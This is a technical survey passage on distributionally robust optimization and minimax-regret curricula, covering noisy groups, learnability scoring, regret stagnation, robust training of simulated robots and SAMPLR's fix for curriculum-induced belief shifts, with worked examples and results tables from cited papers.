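The most direct solution is to have someone check the labels and groups of a small set of examples. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights the remaining training examples by their estimated effect on performance on such a set. A real minority example therefore gets a high weight and a mislabelled one gets a weight near zero, even if both have the same loss. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels outside the checked set were wrong. The paper concludes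 that developers with a limited labelling budget should spend more of it on the quality of the checked set.

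## Noisy groups and unsolvable levels: regret in place of loss

A group can have a high loss even when none of its examples is corrupted, because the available information may not be enough to predict the outcome. Trimming outliers doesn't help if the whole group is noisy. Ranking groups by regret can help, because regret leaves out the loss that no available model could remove.

### A constant distribution and a noisy one

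Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example in which using regret instead of loss changes the answer. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal chance. The task is to estimate the average with a single number under squared-error loss, and the only candidates are 0.3 and 0.6.

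On the constant distribution, the estimate 0.3 has a loss of (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04, and 0.6 has a loss of (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. On the noisy distribution, their expected losses are ½(0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.29 and ½(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.26.

| Measure | Estimate 0.3 | Estimate 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss, constant distribution | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Loss, noisy distribution | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Worst loss | 0.29 | 0.26 |
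| Regret, constant distribution | 0 | 0.21 |
| Regret, noisy distribution | 0.03 | 0 |
| Worst regret | 0.03 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6 and minimax regret picks 0.3. Compared with 0.3, an estimate of 0.6 lowers the loss on the noisy distribution by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant one by 0.21. DRO still picks 0.6 because the noise adds 0.25 to the loss on the noisy distribution whatever the estimate. That distribution therefore has the higher loss at both estimates, and DRO minimizes only the higher loss.

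The pattern is even clearer if the candidates include every number from 0 to 1. DRO then picks 0.5, the average of the noisy distribution, as it would without the constant distribution. Minimax regret picks 0.3, halfway between the two averages, with a regret of 0.04 on each distribution. If the noisy distribution always produced 0.5 instead, DRO would also pick 0.3.

Medical data often have this structure. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) uses data from several sites to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between patients. The worst-case loss includes a term for the noise in individual effects, so minimizing it can let a few noisy sites dominate the estimate. The worst-case regret does not include this term.

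Differences in noise also weaken DRO's guarantees for new environments. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) considers new environments in which the relationship between inputs and outcome is a mixture of the relationships seen in training. A model's largest regret in these environments is no higher than its largest regret in the training environments. The same bound holds for squared error if the noise is equally strong in every environment, but it can fail if the noise varies.

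### When regret makes the worse choice

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case, with three models and two distributions, in which DRO arguably chooses better. This version sets a small constant from their example to 0.01.

| Model | Loss, distribution 1 | Loss, distribution 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

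DRO picks model Z and minimax regret picks model Y. Y is better than Z by 0.01 on distribution 1 but worse by 0.5 on distribution 2, so few people would want Y.

Model X causes the problem, even though neither rule selects it. Because X has zero loss on distribution 1, Y and Z both have regret of about 0.5 there, which hides the large difference between them on distribution 2. If we remove X, the best loss on distribution 1 becomes 0.5, the worst regret of Z falls to 0.01, and minimax regret picks Z. The choice between two models can therefore depend on a third that nobody would use. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this could happen in practice when the distributions have very different best models, possibly because of overfitting.

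Their general guarantee has a similar condition. Suppose no target distribution makes any example more than $B$ times as likely as it is in training. For bounded, smoothly varying losses, they proved that minimizing the worst regret on $n$ training examples gives a model whose worst regret is within about $B/\sqrt{n}$ of the lowest achievable. But that minimum may be high if no single model does well on every distribution.

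### Estimating the best achievable loss

Minimizing regret requires an estimate of the best achievable loss on each group. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves a complete ERM problem at every iteration, which is slow on large datasets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, avoid this by training one extra model per group alongside the shared model. Each round has four steps:

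1. Draw one example from every group.
2. Update each group's own model on that group's example.
3. On each example, subtract the loss of the group's own model from the loss of the shared model, and increase the group's weight according to the difference.
4. Update the shared model on all the examples, using the group weights.

Early in training, the groups' own models are poor, so these models' losses are too high and the algorithm underestimates regret. For convex losses, Zhang and colleagues proved that this error shrinks fast enough for the method to converge at nearly the best possible rate. On a census dataset with six groups defined by race and sex, their method reached a target regret in 20 seconds, while the earlier algorithm took 142 seconds.

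They also compared regret with loss on six artificial distributions in which between 5% and 30% of the labels were wrong. Group DRO had the lower loss on the two noisiest distributions, and minimizing regret gave the lower loss on the other four. This difference follows from the two objectives, and which result is better depends on whether small gains on the noisy groups justify the extra effort.

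Training an extra model for each group takes a lot of compute when there are many groups. Comparing every group with a single reference model takes less, and researchers also use this approach to weight sources of pretraining text.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to patients who have had different medical tests. Each combination of tests defines a group. More tests can only lower the best achievable loss if the model can ignore useless ones, so a group with few tests may have a high loss that no training can remove.

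They estimate the best loss for a group by training several kinds of model on that group alone and measuring the loss on held-out patients. An estimate that is too high would understate the group's regret and lead the adversary to neglect the group, so they subtract a margin from each estimate. The margin is larger for groups with fewer patients.

Using data from a US health survey of 17,005 adults, they gave each of three groups different information for predicting cardiovascular disease. The groups' estimated best losses were 0.32, 0.25 and 0.29. Their method had a worst-group regret of 0.278, compared with 0.299 for the best alternative. With the survey's original groups, whose best losses were closer together, group DRO on the features that all groups shared had a worst-group loss of 0.523, compared with 0.548 for their method. Their method also changes how groups share information, so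 these comparisons don't isolate the effect of regret. From separate experiments, they conclude that regret helps when the best losses differ and the estimates are reliable.

The estimates of the best loss were unreliable for a dataset of 920 heart patients from four hospitals. For the Swiss hospital, with 123 patients, the margin lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027. A model that reached 0.237 would still seem to have a regret of 0.21, so the adversary would keep favoring that hospital as if it were ranking hospitals by loss. When each hospital had a separate set of features, the method's worst-group regret was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the alternatives. Konti and colleagues say the unreliable estimates are one likely reason.

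### Subtracting a held-out model's loss

Mindermann and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, apply a similar subtraction to single examples. They first train a small model on held-out data and record its loss on every training example. During the main training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a large batch and trains only on the examples with the highest reducible held-out loss:

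$$\text{loss of the current model} - \text{loss of the held-out model}.$$

Suppose the current model has a loss of 3.0 on a mislabelled photograph, and the held-out model, which has never seen the wrong label, has a loss of 2.9. The difference is only 0.1, so the algorithm skips the photograph. On a correctly labelled photograph that the current model hasn't learned yet, the losses might be 2.0 and 0.3. The difference is 1.7, so the algorithm trains on it. If both models have a low loss, the difference is near zero and the example is redundant.

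On Clothing-1M, a large set of clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabelled, this method needed 18 times fewer training steps than ordinary training and was two percentage points more accurate. DRO would have favored the mislabelled photographs.

The method is meant to speed up learning on average, not to guarantee performance on the worst group, and it could easily neglect a rare one. If the held-out data contain few examples of a group, the held-out model will also do badly on it. The current model's loss on that group might be 2.5 and the held-out model's 2.4, and a difference that small looks the same as label noise. Subtracting the losses can distinguish a neglected group from noise only if the held-out model has had enough data to learn the group.

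### Unsolvable levels

Unsolvable levels are the counterpart of noisy groups. An adversary that minimizes the agent's return will favor these levels, although the agent's regret on them is zero.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, measured how much this matters in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot uses laser range readings to reach a goal without hitting anything. A perfect policy would always succeed on a solvable level, so if success counts as 1 and failure as 0, an agent with success rate $p$ on that level has a regret of $1-p$.

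One agent trained on the levels with the highest $1-p$, after all unsolvable levels were excluded, and was one of the two most robust agents in the study. An agent trained with the same score but without the exclusion did poorly because the unsolvable levels ranked highest. Without the exclusion, $1-p$ is the failure rate, so the two results directly compare regret with loss.

In a maze, a simple search can show whether a path to the goal exists. Most tasks have no such check, so the common methods estimate regret from the agent's experience.

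### What regret estimates track

Rutherford and colleagues tested maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, the two regret estimates used with prioritized level replay (PLR) and ACCEL. Both estimates compare the agent's returns with the predictions of its value function.

They collected 2,500 random JaxNav levels, with equal numbers in each of ten bands of a trained PLR agent's success rate. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared the regret scores with its success rate. A good estimate of regret should fall as the success rate rises. Maximum Monte Carlo instead rose slightly. It did not correlate with learnability, $p(1-p)$, which is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many levels the agent had already mastered scored highly.

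The levels in the training buffers had the same problem. These figures are averages over the whole of training.

| Method and score | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
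| Sampling for learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

Methods meant to find the agent's worst failures were therefore spending most of their time on levels it could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause. The robot sees only part of its surroundings, so returns are hard to predict, and both estimates depend on those predictions.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* identifies another cause. Both estimates tend to give unsolvable levels low scores, as they should, but only because they favor levels where the agent has achieved high returns. If the agent has never reached the goal, its best return is low whether the level is impossible or merely hard. The paper's own estimate can give harder levels high scores. Because it relies on the value function to judge what is achievable, it needs separate protection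 against unsolvable levels, so it sets the score to zero for any level that seems unsolvable.

### Learnability and the worst solvable levels

Sampling for learnability (SFL), the method in the last row of the table, scores levels by $p(1-p)$ directly. In JaxNav, it runs the agent on 5,000 random levels after every 50 updates, keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, and trains only on those until the next round. Rutherford and colleagues interpret $p$ as the chance that the agent will experience success on the level and $1-p$ as its room to improve. The extra runs add little time because they happen in parallel and involve no learning. A JaxNav training run took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR and 84 with robust PLR.

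Rutherford and colleagues also changed how to test robustness, because results on a few human-designed mazes reveal little about an agent's worst failures. They generated 10,000 random levels that they knew were solvable and ran each agent ten times on each level. They then reran each agent on the levels where it did worst, for example the bottom 1%. Some levels are in that group only through bad luck, so using the first results would make the agent look worse than it is. The average success rate in the second run is a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), measured on success instead of loss.

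All the methods had similar average success rates in JaxNav, but SFL did much better on the worst levels. In Minigrid, the standard grid maze, most methods did about equally well on the human-designed mazes, but SFL was again clearly ahead on the worst levels. The usual tests would not have shown this difference. Replacing maximum Monte Carlo with learnability in PLR and ACCEL improved both methods, which supports the view that the scores were the main weakness.

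Much of the benefit comes from avoiding levels that the agent always or never solves. A version of SFL that treated all other levels equally still beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, although it did worse than the full method. Another version scored every level that the agent had solved at least once by $1-p$, which is close to true regret. It matched learnability in JaxNav but did poorly on XLand-Minigrid, the larger family of grid tasks. Learnability has proved a better score than the common estimates of regret, but exact regret did better than learnability in the Minigrid tests by Monette and colleagues.

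Another problem with learnability is that it is zero on every case where the agent always fails, including hard cases that a better agent could handle, as *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If the agent solves a level once in 100 attempts, its regret is 0.99 but its learnability is only 0.0099. In ten attempts, it has a 90% chance of failing every time, which gives a measured learnability of zero. This is a serious problem if the aim is to cover rare and difficult situations. The paper, which deals with controllers that must stay out of dangerous states, trains a classifier to predict which cases are feasible. This takes extra work, but it lets the adversary keep presenting a case that is predicted to be feasible even if the agent has never handled it.

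Other recent work uses either learnability or better estimates of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses learnability because of the tests by Rutherford and colleagues. *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret but adds a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what the environment will do next. It also accounts for how much training on one level helps the agent on others, which neither regret nor learnability measures.

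### Regret stagnation

An adversary that maximizes regret can waste training even when regret is measured exactly. Suppose two levels look identical until the agent has chosen a corridor, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Going straight to the goal earns 1.0, and getting there after a wrong turn earns 0.4. A policy designed for either level alone would earn 1.0. An agent that has to handle both can't tell which way to turn, so the best it can guarantee on each is an average of 0.7, by choosing at random with equal probability. Its regret stays at 0.3 however long it trains.

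Suppose the agent has a regret of 0.25 on ordinary mazes, which more training could reduce to zero. The adversary will ignore these mazes and keep choosing the two ambiguous levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) calls this regret stagnation. The minimax-regret guarantee still holds, because the largest regret is already as low as it can be. But the guarantee doesn't distinguish an agent that solves every ordinary maze from one with a regret of 0.3 on all of them, and which one training produces is largely a matter of chance.

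This happens because regret compares the agent with a different ideal policy on each level, while the agent must use one policy for all of them. Dennis and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that one policy can succeed wherever success is possible. The same conflict occurs in the example with the two distributions, where no single estimate can have a regret below 0.04 on both.

Learnability doesn't solve this problem. If the agent guesses which way to turn and a wrong turn counts as a failure, it succeeds half the time, so the ambiguous levels have the highest possible learnability, 0.25. An entropy term like NCC's helps somewhat. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, two ambiguous levels at a regret of 0.3 and one ordinary maze at 0.25, the maze would get 28% of the weight instead of none. Beukman and colleagues accept that stronger entropy regularization could improve results, but much of the training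 would still go to levels where the agent can't improve.

Their remedy, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), repeats the game on fewer and fewer levels:

1. Train the agent and a regret-maximizing adversary until they reach equilibrium.
2. Fix the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose.
3. Start a new adversary that can choose only from the remaining levels, and train the agent only in situations that could not have come from the earlier ones.
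4. Repeat until the adversaries have covered all the levels.

In the example, the agent would keep tossing a coin on the ambiguous levels and then learn the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues proved that each round preserves the original guarantee and never increases the largest regret on the levels that remain. Like the other guarantees for UED, this one assumes that training reaches equilibrium in each round.

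"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" tests ReMiDi against robust PLR, using exact regret as the score so that poor estimates can't explain the results. In one game, the agent pulls one of 64 levers. The correct lever earns 1 point and any other loses 1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, which makes all rewards ten times as large. Guessing at random then gives a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret can't exceed 2 when the correct lever is visible. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely on games with the correct lever hidden. In those games, both methods found it about one time in 64, which is the best possible. When the correct lever was visible, ReMiDi's agent always pulled it, while robust PLR's agent had not learned to use the information.

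The results were similar in mazes. When the adversary could choose T-shaped mazes with an unpredictable goal, robust PLR almost stopped training on ordinary mazes and did worse on them than ReMiDi. In another test, the adversary could blindfold the agent by blanking out its observations. Robust PLR then trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels, though its agent still learned to solve many test mazes.

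In a test with simulated walking robots, some levels required the robot to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. Agents trained with ReMiDi earned far higher average returns on ordinary walking than the others did.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Adversary that minimizes return | ReMiDi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
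| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed all these environments to produce regret stagnation, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In many of those, one policy can do well on every level. They add that the usual regret estimates are inaccurate enough to partly hide the problem, so better estimates could make it more common.

ReMiDi also requires determining whether a given situation could have arisen on an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their test environments, but in more complex ones the agent would probably have to learn it. Their implementation also compromises by training for a fixed time in each round instead of waiting for equilibrium, and by stopping after a small number of rounds. It uses a single network, so later training can change behavior that the theory assumes is fixed.

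## Simulated robots: how far the adversary may shift the environment

In the maze experiments, the researchers fixed the space of levels in advance and studied which levels the adversary should pick. Engineers who train a robot in a simulator also have to decide how large that space should be. Their estimates of mass and friction are never exactly right, so a narrow uncertainty set may leave out the real robot. A very wide one may make the policy overcautious or prevent it from learning at all. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) argues that DRO moves the original problem into this choice of what may vary and by how much, rather than removing it.

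### EPOpt: learning from the worst runs

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained a simulated hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. They described their uncertainty about its body with a distribution over four physical parameters: torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The mass, for example, averaged 6 and ranged from 3 to 9. Each iteration of their algorithm has four steps:

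1. Draw 240 sets of physical parameters.
2. Run the current policy once with each set.
3. Keep the fraction $\alpha$ of runs with the lowest returns, for example the worst 24.
4. Update the policy on those runs only.

This is conditional value at risk (CVaR) applied to environments. A smaller $\alpha$ lets the adversary make difficult combinations of parameters more common, but no value of $\alpha$ lets it choose a mass of 12. The engineer therefore limits the adversary through both the parameter range and $\alpha$. The match to CVaR is approximate because the policy gets only one run per set of parameters, and a run can go badly because of its starting position rather than the robot's body.

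Using a small $\alpha$ from the beginning made learning unstable. The policy improves by repeating what worked in its better runs, and early in training its worst runs contain little worth repeating. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the runs for 100 iterations, then on only the worst fraction for another 100, and tested the policies on a grid of physical parameters. A return above about 2,500 means roughly that the hopper kept going for the whole episode.

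| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed set of parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied parameters, all runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst 50% of runs | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst 20% of runs | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Most of the improvement in the mean comes from domain randomization, which is simply varying the parameters. Training on the worst tenth of runs lowers the mean by another 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile. Both figures fall when training uses only the worst 5%, perhaps because each update then uses only 12 runs. Training on the worst half didn't improve the 10th percentile, so a mild setting doesn't necessarily give part of the benefit.

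The real robot may also differ in ways that the engineers never thought to vary. To test the effect of such a difference, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a policy with the torso mass fixed at 6 and the other three parameters varied, then ran it at other masses. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, so some robustness extends beyond the uncertainty set, but the range was narrower than when training had also varied the mass.

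Data from the target robot can also show where the set should be. In another experiment, the target was a hopper whose mass and friction were far from the center of the initial distribution. After each trial on the target, EPOpt gave more weight to parameters that could explain what had happened, then retrained the policy. After five trials, the policy's return was above 2,500. Learning from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000 trials to match the policy EPOpt found after 11 trials.

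### DRAGEN: searching a learned space of environments

A few numbers can describe a hopper's body, but not the shapes of all the objects in a kitchen. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, Ren and Majumdar (2021) present DRAGEN, which learns its own description of the environments. They want the uncertainty set to contain realistic variations that matter to the task. A set with mugs of every color would be wide but wouldn't help a robot learn to grasp unfamiliar shapes.

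DRAGEN trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each environment into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the environment from that list. A second network uses the same numbers to predict how badly the current policy will do in that environment. DRAGEN limits how steeply this prediction can change as the numbers change, so two environments with very different predictions have to lie far apart in the compressed space. A Wasserstein ball in this space is therefore defined by distances that reflect difficulty.

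Searching the whole ball would be intractable, so DRAGEN charges for distance, as NCC does. Starting from an environment with compressed description $z_0$, it looks for

$$\max_{z} \left[ \hat{C}(z) - \lambda \lVert z - z_0 \rVert \right],$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the predicted cost and $\lambda$ the charge. It moves $z$ uphill in small steps until the predicted cost has risen by a preset amount, rebuilds the environment from the new $z$, and adds it to the training set. The policy then trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats 30 times. Later searches can start from environments that earlier ones generated, so over the whole of training the adversary can move well beyond the first ball.

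In one test, the policy had to swing a pendulum upright using images from a camera mounted on it. The camera viewed a backdrop showing a handwritten digit, and the test digits came from a different collection with more cursive writing. On a scale where 0 means the pendulum hangs still and 1 matches a policy given the pendulum's true position, DRAGEN scored 0.842 for the digit 6. Training without generated images scored 0.733, and training with random changes in the compressed space scored 0.755, so most of the gain came from searching for images on which the policy performs poorly.

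The size of the preset rise in cost mattered a great deal. The 0.842 came from a rise of 20% of the range of predicted costs. Rises of 5% and 10% gave about 0.78, while 40% gave 0.654 and 50% gave 0.514, both worse than using no adversary. Ren and Majumdar attribute these two results to generated images so difficult that training became unstable.

They also trained a robot arm to pick up objects. Success or failure alone was too coarse to guide the search, so they scored each object by the lowest friction at which a grasp held. They then tested three policies from each method on a real arm with 40 common objects. DRAGEN's policies picked up 38 or 39 objects, domain randomization's picked up 36, and policies trained only on the original objects picked up 33 or 34. DRAGEN's lead of two or three objects over domain randomization is small, but it held for all three policies. Domain randomization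 joined simple shapes at random, and the unrealistic objects this produced lowered success on the training set.

DRAGEN uses the 255 objects in its training set to learn what may vary, so it may miss kinds of variation that don't appear among them. Ren and Majumdar suggest also letting engineers specify some of the possible changes.

### Widening the set as the agent improves

EPOpt first trains on all runs and then switches to the worst tenth, which is a simple curriculum over the size of the uncertainty set. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) automate this curriculum with a method called DR-SPCRL.

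At every step of an episode, their adversary can change the probabilities of the next states, as long as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the simulator's probabilities stays below a radius $\rho$. If a step normally goes wrong 10% of the time, a radius of 0.15 lets the adversary raise this to about 30%, and a radius of 1 to about 69%. An untrained agent that faces a radius of 1 from the start has to learn from very pessimistic estimates of what its actions are worth.

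If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, the worst-case value of a step is

$$\max_{\beta \ge 0} \left\{ -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\right] - \beta\rho \right\}.$$

The first term is a softened minimum, the mirror image of the softened maximum in NCC. Only the second term contains $\rho$, so the worst-case value falls by $\beta$ for each unit of extra radius. DR-SPCRL estimates $\beta$ with a network and uses it to set the next radius:

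$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t + \eta\,\left[\,2\kappa(\rho_{\text{target}} - \rho_t) - \beta\,\right].$$

Here $\kappa$ is the strength of the pull toward the target radius and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the target is 1, the current radius is 0.2 and $\kappa$ = 0.5. The pull is then 0.8. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the set grows. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the set shrinks because more robustness would hurt performance too much for now. With $\beta$ steady at 0.3, the radius would settle at 0.7, so the agent might never train at the target.

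Satheesh and colleagues combined DR-SPCRL with three standard learning algorithms on four simulated robots. With PPO and the largest changes to mass, damping and friction, the return was about 2,000 for DR-SPCRL, 1,000 for a radius fixed at 1, and close to zero for ordinary training. In the tests with noisy observations, a fixed radius gave a lower return than ordinary PPO when there was no noise (about 3,000 compared with 3,500), but a much higher return at the highest noise level (about 1,800 compared with 500).

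Across all the tests, DR-SPCRL's returns averaged 11.8% higher than those of methods with fixed radii or simpler schedules and about 1.9 times those of ordinary training. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore seems to come from the robust objective, and a smaller part from the adaptive schedule.

### Measuring the price of robustness

The quantity $\beta$ is the price of a slightly larger set at the current radius. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study the price of the first step away from the expected distribution. If $V(\rho)$ is the worst-case expected cost at radius $\rho$, the worst-case sensitivity is

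$$S = \lim_{\rho \to 0} \frac{V(\rho) - V(0)}{g(\rho)},$$

where $g(\rho)$ is $\sqrt{\rho}$ for smooth divergences such as chi-square and Kullback-Leibler, and $\rho$ for the other sets they consider. For a small set, DRO therefore minimizes the average cost plus $g(\rho)$ times the sensitivity, as in the earlier formula for chi-square balls. What the sensitivity measures depends on the kind of set. The table applies their formulas to the two models from the background section.

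| Uncertainty set | Worst-case sensitivity | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chi-square ball | √2 × standard deviation of the loss | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Limit on the total change in probabilities | Half the range of the loss | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Mixture of the average and CVaR at 10% | CVaR minus average | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| No weight above (1 + $\rho$) times its original value | Average minus lowest loss | 0.045 | 0.005 |

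In each row, model 2 has a higher average loss but much lower sensitivity. The last row measures only how far the best outcomes lie below the average, which is an odd thing to protect against if the concern is rare disasters.

Gotoh and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the example of a shop deciding how much stock to order. Demand is usually low but occasionally very high, and an order of 24 units minimizes the average cost. A chi-square ball with a radius of 1.7 raises the order to 44, which shortens the tail of costly outcomes. Capping the weights as in the last row of the table, with a radius of 0.45, instead lowers the order to 18 and lengthens that tail. By the chi-square measure, the order of 18 is more fragile than the order of 24, which was chosen without regard to robustness.

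They suggest choosing the radius by plotting average cost against sensitivity. In the shop example, a chi-square radius of 0.114 cuts the sensitivity by about 10%, from 211 to 190, but cuts the expected profit by 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. The plot doesn't show whether the lower sensitivity is worth the lost profit, but a loss this large may be a reason to change the problem instead, for example by arranging to return unsold stock.

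These formulas also raise a doubt about DR-SPCRL. With a Kullback-Leibler ball, the worst-case value initially falls in proportion to $\sqrt{\rho}$, so the drop in value per unit of radius, $\beta$, is largest when the set is smallest. If the value of the next state has a standard deviation of 10, $\beta$ is about 71 at a radius of 0.01. With a target of 1 and $\kappa$ = 1, the pull toward the target is never more than 2, so the exact rule would shrink the radius to zero. If the simulator has no randomness, as is usual for these robots, every Kullback-Leibler ball contains only one outcome and the exact method is the same as ordinary training. The gains that Satheesh and colleagues measured therefore seem to depend on how their network approximates $\beta$. They are better evidence for widening the set gradually than for the theory behind the rule.

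A single radius can also mix up different kinds of uncertainty. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) uses one radius for beliefs about a hidden parameter and another for the uncertainty that remains once the parameter is known. For a robot, the hidden parameter might be its mass, and the remaining uncertainty might include a random slip of the foot. Enough trials reveal the mass and reduce the sensitivity to beliefs about it to zero, but the sensitivity to slips remains. By this reasoning, EPOpt's trials on the target robot justify a smaller set of masses but not necessarily a smaller allowance for slips.

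### Black ice and wrong beliefs

Even with a sensible range of environments, an adversary can do harm by changing how often something happens. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car and black ice, which the car can't see in advance. A curriculum might include many icy roads because they are difficult, and the car would then learn that ice is common and drive too slowly in fair weather.

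This can happen only with facts the agent can't infer from what it has observed. If it can see the walls of a maze, the best policy doesn't depend on how often training included those walls. When the agent has to guess, the best action depends on how often each possibility is true, and the curriculum has changed those frequencies.

Jiang and colleagues first tested this in a game where the agent breaks through locked doors in up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the agent cannot tell which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana, and the apple is correct 70% of the time. Always choosing the apple gives an average reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, while always choosing the banana gives 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The apple becomes the better choice only if it is correct more than 10/13 of the time, or about 77%, so a fairly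 small shift in the training levels can change which fruit the agent should choose.

An adversary that maximizes regret has a reason to make such shifts. When the agent prefers bananas, the adversary picks levels where the apple is correct, and when the agent's preference changes, the adversary switches too. At equilibrium, the agent would choose the banana with probability 10/13 and earn about 2.8 under the true frequencies, not much below 3.0. In practice, robust prioritized level replay (PLR) kept switching between the two fruits and did worse than domain randomization. The best agent came from a simple correction in which PLR chose the rooms but always drew the correct fruit at the true 70% rate.

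This correction prevents the curriculum from giving extra practice on ice. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), which separates the situations the agent gets into from the consequences it learns from:

1. PLR picks a track, including its ice, and the agent drives on it.
2. At each step, the algorithm calculates how likely ice is on the road ahead, given its true frequency and what the car has already driven over.
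3. It copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator and places new ice on the road ahead at that rate.
4. The agent's action takes effect in the second simulator, and the agent trains on the result.

In their racing experiment, the rate of ice varies by track and averages about 6%. The estimate for the rest of a track rises to 17% if 5 of the first 20 sections were icy, and falls to 3% if none were. The agent can therefore practice often on icy tracks without learning to expect that most tracks are icy.

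They tested the agents on copies of Formula 1 circuits. The table gives average returns, and "PLR, true ice rate" is the simple correction.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | PLR, true ice rate | SAMPLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
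| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

The simple correction did as well as SAMPLR under the true distribution. SAMPLR's advantage was clearest at 40% and 60% ice, and no method performed well at 80%. SAMPLR took 42 hours to train, compared with 24 for the others.

Robust PLR showed the agent less ice than domain randomization did, whereas the driving example predicts that it would fail by showing more. Jiang and colleagues think this is because cars earn higher returns on dry tracks and the regret estimates grow with returns. A developer who expects an adversary to find the dangerous cases should therefore check which cases it picks.

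SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any state, which is common, but it also requires the true frequencies, which developers may not know. Jiang and colleagues proved that, at equilibrium, the agent acts almost optimally given those frequencies in the situations that arise on every level, including rare ones. Developers often turn to worst-case training because they doubt their estimates of the frequencies. If real roads are icy more often than they estimate, SAMPLR will train the agent to act on that underestimate.

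### Shifting the inputs but not the labels

The same problem occurs in supervised learning when the adversary can reweight whole examples, labels included. Suppose 100 patients have identical test results, and 90 of them recover. A model that minimizes average loss predicts a 90% chance of recovery. With CVaR at 10%, the adversary can put all the weight on the ten who didn't recover. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the model minimizes its worst-case loss by predicting 50%, as if the data contained no information about recovery.

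In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) call this joint DRO and propose marginal DRO as an alternative. In marginal DRO, the adversary can make these patients more or less common but cannot change their 90% recovery rate. The adversary ranks inputs by their expected loss rather than the loss that happened to occur, so it does not give examples extra weight merely because their outcomes were unlucky. The worst-case loss is generally higher under joint DRO than under marginal DRO, unless the input fully determines the label. Duchi and colleagues also connect joint DRO to the earlier result that divergence balls can leave the best classifier unchanged.

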